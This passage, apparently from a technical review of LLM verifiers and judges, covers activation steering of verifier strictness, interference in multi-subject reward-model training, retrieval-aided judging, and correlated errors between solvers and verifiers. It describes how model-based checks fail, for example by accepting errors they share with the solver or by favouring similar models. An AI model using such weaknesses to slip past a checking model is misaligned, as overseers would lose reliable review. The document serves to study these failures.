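| HANS | 69.2 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 86.0 |
| MMLU-Pro without mathematics | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
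| Schedules | 90.4 | 97.2 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| Swapped objects | 90.0 | 96.0 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| Word sorting | 41.6 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 29.6 |

The Llama verifier improved significantly on HANS and all three puzzles, which require little outside knowledge. It did not improve on MMLU-Pro, where facts matter more. A checking skill would produce this pattern. None of the Qwen verifier's changes were statistically significant.

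The Llama gains are best-of-N results, so a shifted threshold can't explain them. On ProcessBench, the chance that a correct step outscored a wrong one also rose, from 67% to 77% for Llama and from 76% to 86% for Qwen.

As with the medical verifier, training may mainly have taught the models to express in a single word judgements they could already make. Training on 10,000 steps worked about as well as training on all 40,000. Two Llama verifiers trained on ordinary mathematics also improved on HANS, and one of them scored 98.8% on schedules, so this kind of transfer doesn't require training on formal logic. If formal logic training had taught a skill that both models lacked, the Qwen verifier should also have improved more on the unrelated tasks.

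Training on exact logic can make a verifier too strict. In one mathematics solution, the solver harmlessly rounded 5.444… to 5.44. The untrained Llama model gave the step a score of 1.00, while the FoVer verifier gave it 0.68.

### Changing a verifier's strictness from inside

In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed how readily generative verifiers accept a step, without retraining the verifiers. The verifiers write a paragraph about each step, with a blank line between paragraphs. The researchers suspected that the model's internal state at the blank line already leans toward accepting or rejecting the next step.

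They had the verifier check each of 500 faulty mathematics solutions 16 times, and kept the solutions where it sometimes found the error and sometimes accepted everything. For each outcome, they averaged the internal states at the blank line before the paragraph about the wrong step. The difference gives a direction toward strictness:

d = (average state before a correct rejection) − (average state before a wrong acceptance)

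While the verifier checks a new solution, they replace its state h at each blank line with

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖

Here α sets the strength of the change, and the rescaling keeps the state at its original length. They built a similar direction toward leniency from checks of flawless solutions.

On the MATH part of ProcessBench, Qwen3-8B accepted 33.3% fewer faulty solutions under the best strict setting and rejected 56.5% fewer flawless ones under the best lenient setting. Applying either direction to every solution tended to make the opposite mistake more common, so the effect is mostly a shift in the model's threshold for accepting a solution.

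The written checks changed along with the verdicts. In one solution, the solver simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The unmodified verifier repeated the step and accepted it. With the strict direction added, it computed x + 59 and rejected the step. The verifier could already do the arithmetic, so its original check had only justified a verdict it was already likely to give. A written check is therefore not always evidence that the verifier tested the step.

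The researchers then added a small classifier that uses the verifier's state, before the verifier starts writing, to estimate whether the solution is correct. The estimate determines whether to make the verifier stricter, more lenient or neither. With this method, FARE-20B, a verifier already trained for evaluation, located the error in 37.3% of faulty competition-level solutions, up from 28.5%, and accepted 81.0% of flawless ones, up from 76.2%. Because both rates rose, a shifted threshold alone can't explain the improvement. The classifier seems to make better use of information the verifier already had, although training it required labelled solutions.

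Zhou and colleagues did not test the method outside mathematics. The steering directions, the classifier and both benchmarks use mathematical problems. A direction that made a verifier stricter about algebra might also make it stricter about medicine, but being stricter would not help it recognize which medical claims are false.

### Interference between subjects

If one checking skill served every subject, training on several subjects at once should help in all of them. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan et al., 2026) found that such training can also do harm. Its preference models write a critique and then pick the better of two whole responses, without judging individual steps. Because a model must always pick one of the two, it can't raise its accuracy just by becoming stricter.

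The researchers trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by reinforcement learning on a growing mixture of subjects. The table gives its accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training subjects | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Mathematics | 68.9 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2 | 92.6 | 93.8 |

Training on mathematics improved judgements of code by nearly 5 points but lowered accuracy on safety by 3 points. The gain in code is in line with the transfer that Chen and colleagues found in step verifiers. It could reflect a shared checking skill or better use of what the base model knew about programming. A safety judgement depends on how harmful a response is and whether a refusal is reasonable, and practice with mathematical correctness doesn't teach either.

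Su and colleagues explain the interference through gradients, which are the directions in which training changes the model's parameters. Let g_e be the gradient of the loss L_e in subject e, λ_e that subject's weight in the mixture, and η the size of the training step. One step on the mixture changes the loss in subject e by approximately

ΔL_e ≈ −η [ λ_e‖g_e‖² + Σ λ_d (g_e · g_d) ], summed over the other subjects d

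The first term always lowers the loss. Each of the other terms lowers it further when the two subjects' gradients point in similar directions, and raises it when they point in opposing ones. Suppose all weights are equal and ‖g_e‖² is 1 for mathematics. If the dot product of g_e with the code gradient is 0.2 and with the safety gradient is −0.6, the total is 0.6 instead of 1, and the loss in mathematics falls 40% more slowly than it would with the mathematics term alone.

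To avoid this conflict, they trained a separate specialist for each subject and used them to teach one student model. The student writes a critique, and the specialist for that subject scores each token by how likely the specialist would have been to write it. Averaged over 16 sets of test questions, the student scored 76.1%, compared with 72.7% for the model trained on the mixture and 75.1% for the specialists in their own subjects. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model, the student scored 75.4%, the mixture model 71.5% and the specialists 77.4%.

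One model can therefore judge all three subjects well, so much of the interference comes from the training method rather than from a basic incompatibility between the subjects. Transfer to subjects outside the training set was weaker. On everyday chat, the student built from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 61.0%, compared with 59.4% for the untrained model and 58.1% for the mixture model. In creative writing, the student was better than the mixture model at ranking the best response above all the others, but worse at comparing responses in pairs.

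## Missing facts and errors shared with the solver

The inherited-knowledge hypothesis predicts that a verifier's verdicts will become much more accurate when it is given the facts it lacks. It also predicts that a verifier will miss more of a solver's errors when the two models have learned the same falsehoods. Neither prediction depends on how the verifier was trained.

Researchers have tested both predictions mostly with outcome verifiers, which are language models that judge whole answers and are usually prompted rather than trained. The results may not all apply to step verifiers. They probably apply to a step that states a single fact, because judging that step is much like judging a short answer to a factual question. They are less likely to apply to a step that derives something from earlier steps.

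### Judging with and without a web search

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had two solvers, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, answer 2,000 questions from each of four factual question sets. Four judges assessed each answer twice, first from their own knowledge and then with the top three web search results for the question added to the prompt. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on Qwen3-8B's answers for two of the judges.

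| Questions | Qwen3-8B judge, no search | Qwen3-8B judge, search | Llama-3.1-8B judge, no search | Llama-3.1-8B judge, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71 | 84 | 77 | 82 |
| Natural Questions | 54 | 79 | 63 | 78 |
| HotpotQA | 58 | 76 | 68 | 78 |
| PopQA | 44 | 88 | 68 | 88 |

Searching raised accuracy in all 32 combinations of solver, judge and question set. The gains were smallest on TriviaQA, at 3 to 13 points, and largest on PopQA, at 11 to 44 points. PopQA has many questions about little-known people and works, which a model of this size is less likely to have learned about. The inherited-knowledge hypothesis predicts larger gains on such obscure facts.

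The 44-point gain probably overstates how many facts the Qwen judge was missing. A judge's accuracy can fall below 50% if it accepts nearly everything a weak solver writes. If the search results then made it stricter, its accuracy would rise even on answers where the results added little information. The prompt also asked for the decision before a brief explanation, so writing the explanation could not help the judge recall relevant facts in time to use them. A generative verifier that explained its reasoning before deciding might have done better without the search and gained less from it.

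Judges of different sizes scored similarly when given search results. On Llama-3.1-70B's answers to PopQA, all four scored between 75% and 77%. The remaining mistakes may therefore have come less from the judges than from the search results or the labels, which relied on another language model to match answers to a reference.

### Judging with and without the source document

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested judges on text that was supposed to follow a source. One of its datasets, LLM-AggreFact, contains claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The paper measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

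Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Providing the document raised scores by about 0.2, while the choice of judge changed them by about 0.02, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

One of their examples comes from a system that answers questions using retrieved passages. A user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages did not give enough information. A judge that read only this answer found no error in three attempts. When it also had the passages, it pointed out that the first one gave a price range per square foot.

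No amount of pretraining could have taught the judge what those passages contained. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of missing evidence from facts that the judge never learned, such as the current dosage of a drug. LLM-AggreFact mostly tests the first kind, so the large gain on it is weaker evidence about gaps in a base model's knowledge than the search experiment is. A verifier in medicine or law needs both the details of the case and the general facts that apply to it.

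In another test by Kumar and colleagues, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. If that holds for step verifiers, a paragraph from a drug's label might be enough to check a step about that drug. The hard part would be finding the right paragraph, since a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false alarms per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

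A much smaller model that generates no text estimates whether one sentence follows from another, and a program combines those estimates into a verdict. Given the source, this method found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for the language-model judge, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It did little better than guessing on summaries, where the wording differs more from the source. Scoring can therefore work as well as generating text when the input contains the relevant facts and the wording is close.

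### When supplied information fails to help

Giving a judge information can also stop it from noticing errors it would otherwise have caught. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with internet technical standards, which newer documents often replace. A judge had to decide whether an answer cited a standard that was still in force. It could read the title, date and abstract of the old and new documents, and in some conditions it also got a line from an official-looking record of replacements.

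For 24 replaced standards, the researchers removed the replacement from the record, so the line listed the old document as in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 faulty citations from the texts alone but only 1 with the incomplete record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to 0. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete helped the first three models catch most of the citations they had missed because of it, but also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

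A step verifier that uses an incomplete drug database could fail in the same way. If the database lists no interaction between two drugs, the verifier may accept a dangerous combination that it would have flagged without the database.

Judges sometimes make the opposite mistake and ignore what they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with other answers and told judges to grade against the replacements. The judges often failed when the reference conflicted with what they had learned in training. This suggests that a false belief may be harder to correct than a missing fact. But the evidence is indirect, because the swapped references were artificial and often implausible. A judge that resists a false reference might still accept a true one that corrects its own mistake.

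These two results are compatible if judges rely on supplied text mainly when their training hasn't given them a firm answer. Few models are likely to have memorized which of two technical standards is current, so the judges relied on the record. The reference answers, however, contradicted what the judges had already learned.

### Whether a judge can answer the question itself

If judging depends on knowledge, models that answer questions well should also judge answers well. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models both as solvers and as verifiers, on questions covering mathematics, the subjects in MMLU-Pro, and reasoning in ordinary language. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning and then accepted or rejected a whole solution.

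On questions of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, the correlation between how well a model answered questions and its balanced accuracy as a verifier was above 0.9. On hard questions, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time, better solvers were hardly better verifiers. In mathematics, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, and on hard questions of ordinary-language reasoning the verifiers did worse than guessing.

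A verifier that only lacked the answer would be right about half the time on this measure, so doing worse than guessing requires a systematic mistake. The verifiers may have been prone to the same errors as the solvers, and so accepted the solvers' wrong answers and rejected correct ones.

The strong correlation on medium questions fits the inherited-knowledge hypothesis but does not prove it, because larger models tend to be better at most things, including following instructions and reasoning carefully. Comparing one judge's performance across questions is a more direct test. Krumdick and colleagues did this in *No Free Labels* (2025), which Zhou and colleagues cite, and found that a judge's performance changed significantly depending on whether it could answer the question. Even then, the questions a model can't answer may be harder to judge for other reasons.

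On MedPRMBench, accuracy on medical exam questions did not predict how well open models judged steps, probably in part because the models differed so much in strictness.

Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solved the problem in their written reasoning and compared the solver's answer with their own. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrong rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. Gaps in knowledge can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed errors. A verifier that has wrongly learned that protamine reverses warfarin might accept that claim from one solver and reject another solver's correct claim that vitamin K does.

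Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) based *JudgeBench* on the premise that a model that struggles to answer a question will also struggle to judge its own answers. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. From its answers they made 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing at telling them apart.

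That result comes partly from how JudgeBench selects its questions. It leaves out questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly, where judging would probably be easy, and questions that GPT-4o always got wrong, which are the most likely to involve a firm false belief. JudgeBench therefore measures judging on questions that a model gets right only some of the time, so it doesn't show how a model judges errors that it would make every time.

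### Why shared errors weaken a check

A verifier's average accuracy can be misleading when it checks a related solver. Suppose a verifier catches 80% of wrong solutions in a general test, where few of the errors rest on false beliefs that it shares. When an error does rest on such a belief, it catches only 40%. If half of a particular solver's errors are of that kind, the verifier catches

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

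of that solver's errors.

A drop in the share of errors a verifier catches can have a proportionally larger effect on the answers it accepts. Suppose the solver is right 70% of the time and the verifier accepts 95% of its correct solutions. Out of 100 solutions, the verifier accepts 66.5 correct ones. If it catches 80% of the 30 wrong ones, it also accepts 6 wrong solutions, or 8% of what passes. If it catches 60%, it accepts 12 wrong solutions, or 15% of what passes.

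Adding another verifier doesn't help much if it has learned the same false information as the first. Two verifiers that each miss 20% of errors independently would both miss only 4%. But suppose half of all errors come from the shared false information, and both verifiers miss the same 60% of those. If they still miss 20% of the other errors independently, both miss 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 60% = 32% of all errors, eight times as many.

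Averaging several written checks from one verifier reduces the random variation between them, but a false claim the verifier has learned will tend to appear in most of them. Sampling more candidate solutions may not help either. If the solver has strongly learned the same claim, most of its attempts will contain the error, and a weighted vote will favour it.

### How often models make the same mistake

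*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures overlap by taking multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counting how often they chose the same wrong option. Using only these questions keeps two accurate models from appearing similar just because both are usually right. If each question has ten options and wrong answers are spread evenly, two unrelated models would choose the same wrong option on one in nine of these questions, on average.

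The overlap was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate. Some agreement would occur even without shared training, because certain wrong options are plausible to any solver. That could explain part of the overlap between accurate models, which have ruled out the less plausible options. It is less likely to explain the higher overlap between models with the same developer or architecture.

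Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that also uses the probabilities models assign to each option. It compares observed agreement with the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

To find c_obs, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give each option, add these products for each question, and average over the questions. If p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to correct answers and every question has m options, the agreement expected by chance is

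c_exp = p̄₁ p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (m − 1)

The first term covers agreement on the right answer, and the second chance agreement on a wrong one. Suppose two models each answer 60% of ten-option questions correctly and are always fully confident. Chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/9, or about 0.38. If they choose the same option 60% of the time, κ is about 0.36. It would be 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones.

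Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked 39 models' free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions as right or wrong, without a reference answer. The researchers calculated similarity separately, from multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy (partial correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model had scored 51%.

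Verifiers would produce this pattern if they accepted mistakes they share with the solver. A preference for familiar wording could also contribute, if models that choose the same answers also write alike. Wording is a less direct explanation, though, because similarity was measured from the options the models chose rather than the text of their answers.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If that trend holds for current systems, choosing a verifier from another developer would help less with strong models than with weak ones.

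### Checking a solver from the same family

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared three arrangements: a model checking its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. They used 37 models and nine sets of questions. The verifiers wrote out their reasoning and then accepted or rejected each solution.

They measured how much a solver would gain if it kept trying until the verifier accepted a solution:

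gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − solver's accuracy

Suppose a solver is right half the time and the verifier accepts 45 of every 50 correct solutions. If the verifier also accepts 10 of every 50 wrong ones, 45 of the 55 accepted solutions are correct, so accuracy among accepted solutions is 82%, up from 50%. If it accepts 30 of every 50 wrong ones because it is closely related to the solver, accuracy rises only to 60%.

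Gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked those of models from other families. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Among 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar.

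Besides shared beliefs, another possible reason is that some models already check their work while solving. Signs of self-checking, such as "let me check", appeared in 96% of solutions by the Qwen3 reasoning models and 73% of those by the DeepSeek reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has checked its work has already removed the errors it can easily find, so a second check by the same model finds fewer. This would happen even if the remaining errors came from weak reasoning rather than false beliefs.

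The solver's strength also affects how many errors a verifier catches. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. The verifier and the stronger solver are both Qwen models, but nearly all the verifiers had more trouble with stronger solvers. Strong solvers made fewer obvious mistakes, and their wrong solutions were consistent from start to finish. Faulty answer keys may also contribute, because a strong solver makes fewer real errors, so a larger share of its answers marked wrong may be correct.

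In the search experiment by Badshah and colleagues, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B judged the same answers, which allows another comparison between model families. The table shows the Llama judge's accuracy minus the Qwen judge's, in points, before they received search results.

| Questions | Llama judge's lead on Qwen3-8B's answers | Llama judge's lead on Llama-3.1-70B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6 | −6 |
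| Natural Questions | 9 | 0 |
| HotpotQA | 10 | −1 |
| PopQA | 24 | 3 |

On every set, the Llama judge did relatively better when the answers came from the Qwen model. When the judges had search results, they were within 3 points of each other in every case. Shared errors would explain both findings, because each judge would miss its own family's errors unless the search results contradicted them. But the Llama judge may have done relatively better on the Qwen model's answers because it was stricter. The Qwen solver is much smaller than the Llama one and probably made more mistakes, and a stricter judge would do relatively better on a less accurate solver's answers.

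A step verifier can help even when it shares a base model with the solver, since VersaPRM and ContextPRM both improved the answers of the Llama model they came from. Neither paper compares its verifier with one from another model family that was given the same training and tested on the same solutions. That comparison would be the most direct test of how much shared errors weaken a step verifier.

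### Whether scoring and writing judges make different mistakes

Combining verifiers that write with verifiers that only score would reduce shared errors if the two kinds failed on different items. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this on essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies that people had already judged. Each judgement concerned one criterion in a grading rubric.

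One study compared two models that return probabilities without writing text, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models that reason before answering, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much to run, but neither Jev nor Decider was significantly less accurate in more than 6 of 27 comparisons.

The two kinds of judge mostly made the same mistakes. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Even independent errors would often match because a rubric has only a few possible ratings.

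Combining the two kinds of verifier brought little improvement. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that kept the scoring model's confident verdicts and sent the uncertain ones to a language model. Even when they chose the confidence thresholds using the correct answers, the system was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. More reasoning effort and more expensive language models did not change this conclusion.

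These shared mistakes may not be shared false beliefs about the world. Most of the tests used graded ratings, where people disagree and the recorded label may be doubtful. In the essay dataset, 46.8% of the labels were averages exactly halfway between two ratings, which the researchers rounded up. Jev and all the language models tended to give lower ratings than people did on six of the seven graded datasets. They may have interpreted the rubrics like each other but unlike the human raters.

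The results still give reason to doubt that writing exposes many errors that scoring misses. For step verifiers, the closest comparison would be between a discriminative and a generative verifier built from the same base model. These would share even more of their training than Jev and the language models do, so they would probably overlook many of the same false facts. But writing could help with calculations, which were a small part of these rubric judgements.

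### Errors that are easier to check than to avoid

One reply to these concerns is that checking a solution can be easier than finding one, so a verifier may catch errors in problems it couldn't solve. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A verifier could therefore reject a wrong pair without knowing the right one.

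Lu and colleagues found that this advantage depends on the task. Verification was more accurate relative to solving, and brought larger gains, in school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and the 3-SAT logic puzzle described earlier. In Sudoku, for example, a verifier only has to look for repeated numbers and altered clues. Verification helped less with questions about common knowledge, social science and natural science, because judging an answer required much the same knowledge as producing it.

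The reply therefore holds best for errors that a verifier can detect from the problem and the solution, such as wrong calculations, broken constraints and contradictions between steps. It can also hold for code when the verifier can run tests. It doesn't hold for a false claim about a drug or a statute when the verifier lacks the relevant fact.

A verifier can sometimes catch a factual error even if it can't supply the correct fact, because recognizing a fact can be easier than recalling it. In the earlier medical example, a verifier might reject protamine without being able to name a treatment that reverses warfarin. A solver can also make its factual steps easier to check by quoting a source. The verifier can then compare the claim with the quotation instead of recalling the fact, but the check still depends on the quotation being accurate and relevant.

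A verifier can also lose the advantage by solving the problem again instead of checking the solution. Zhou and colleagues' verifiers often did this, and on hard problems they rejected correct answers because their own were wrong. Requiring a verdict on each step may make this less common, but Khalifa and colleagues found that some prompted models still solved the problem from scratch when asked to check steps.

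The choice of checker matters even on tasks that are easy to check. Lu and colleagues found little gain from self-checking on any of their tasks, while checks by models from other families helped most on mathematics and logic.
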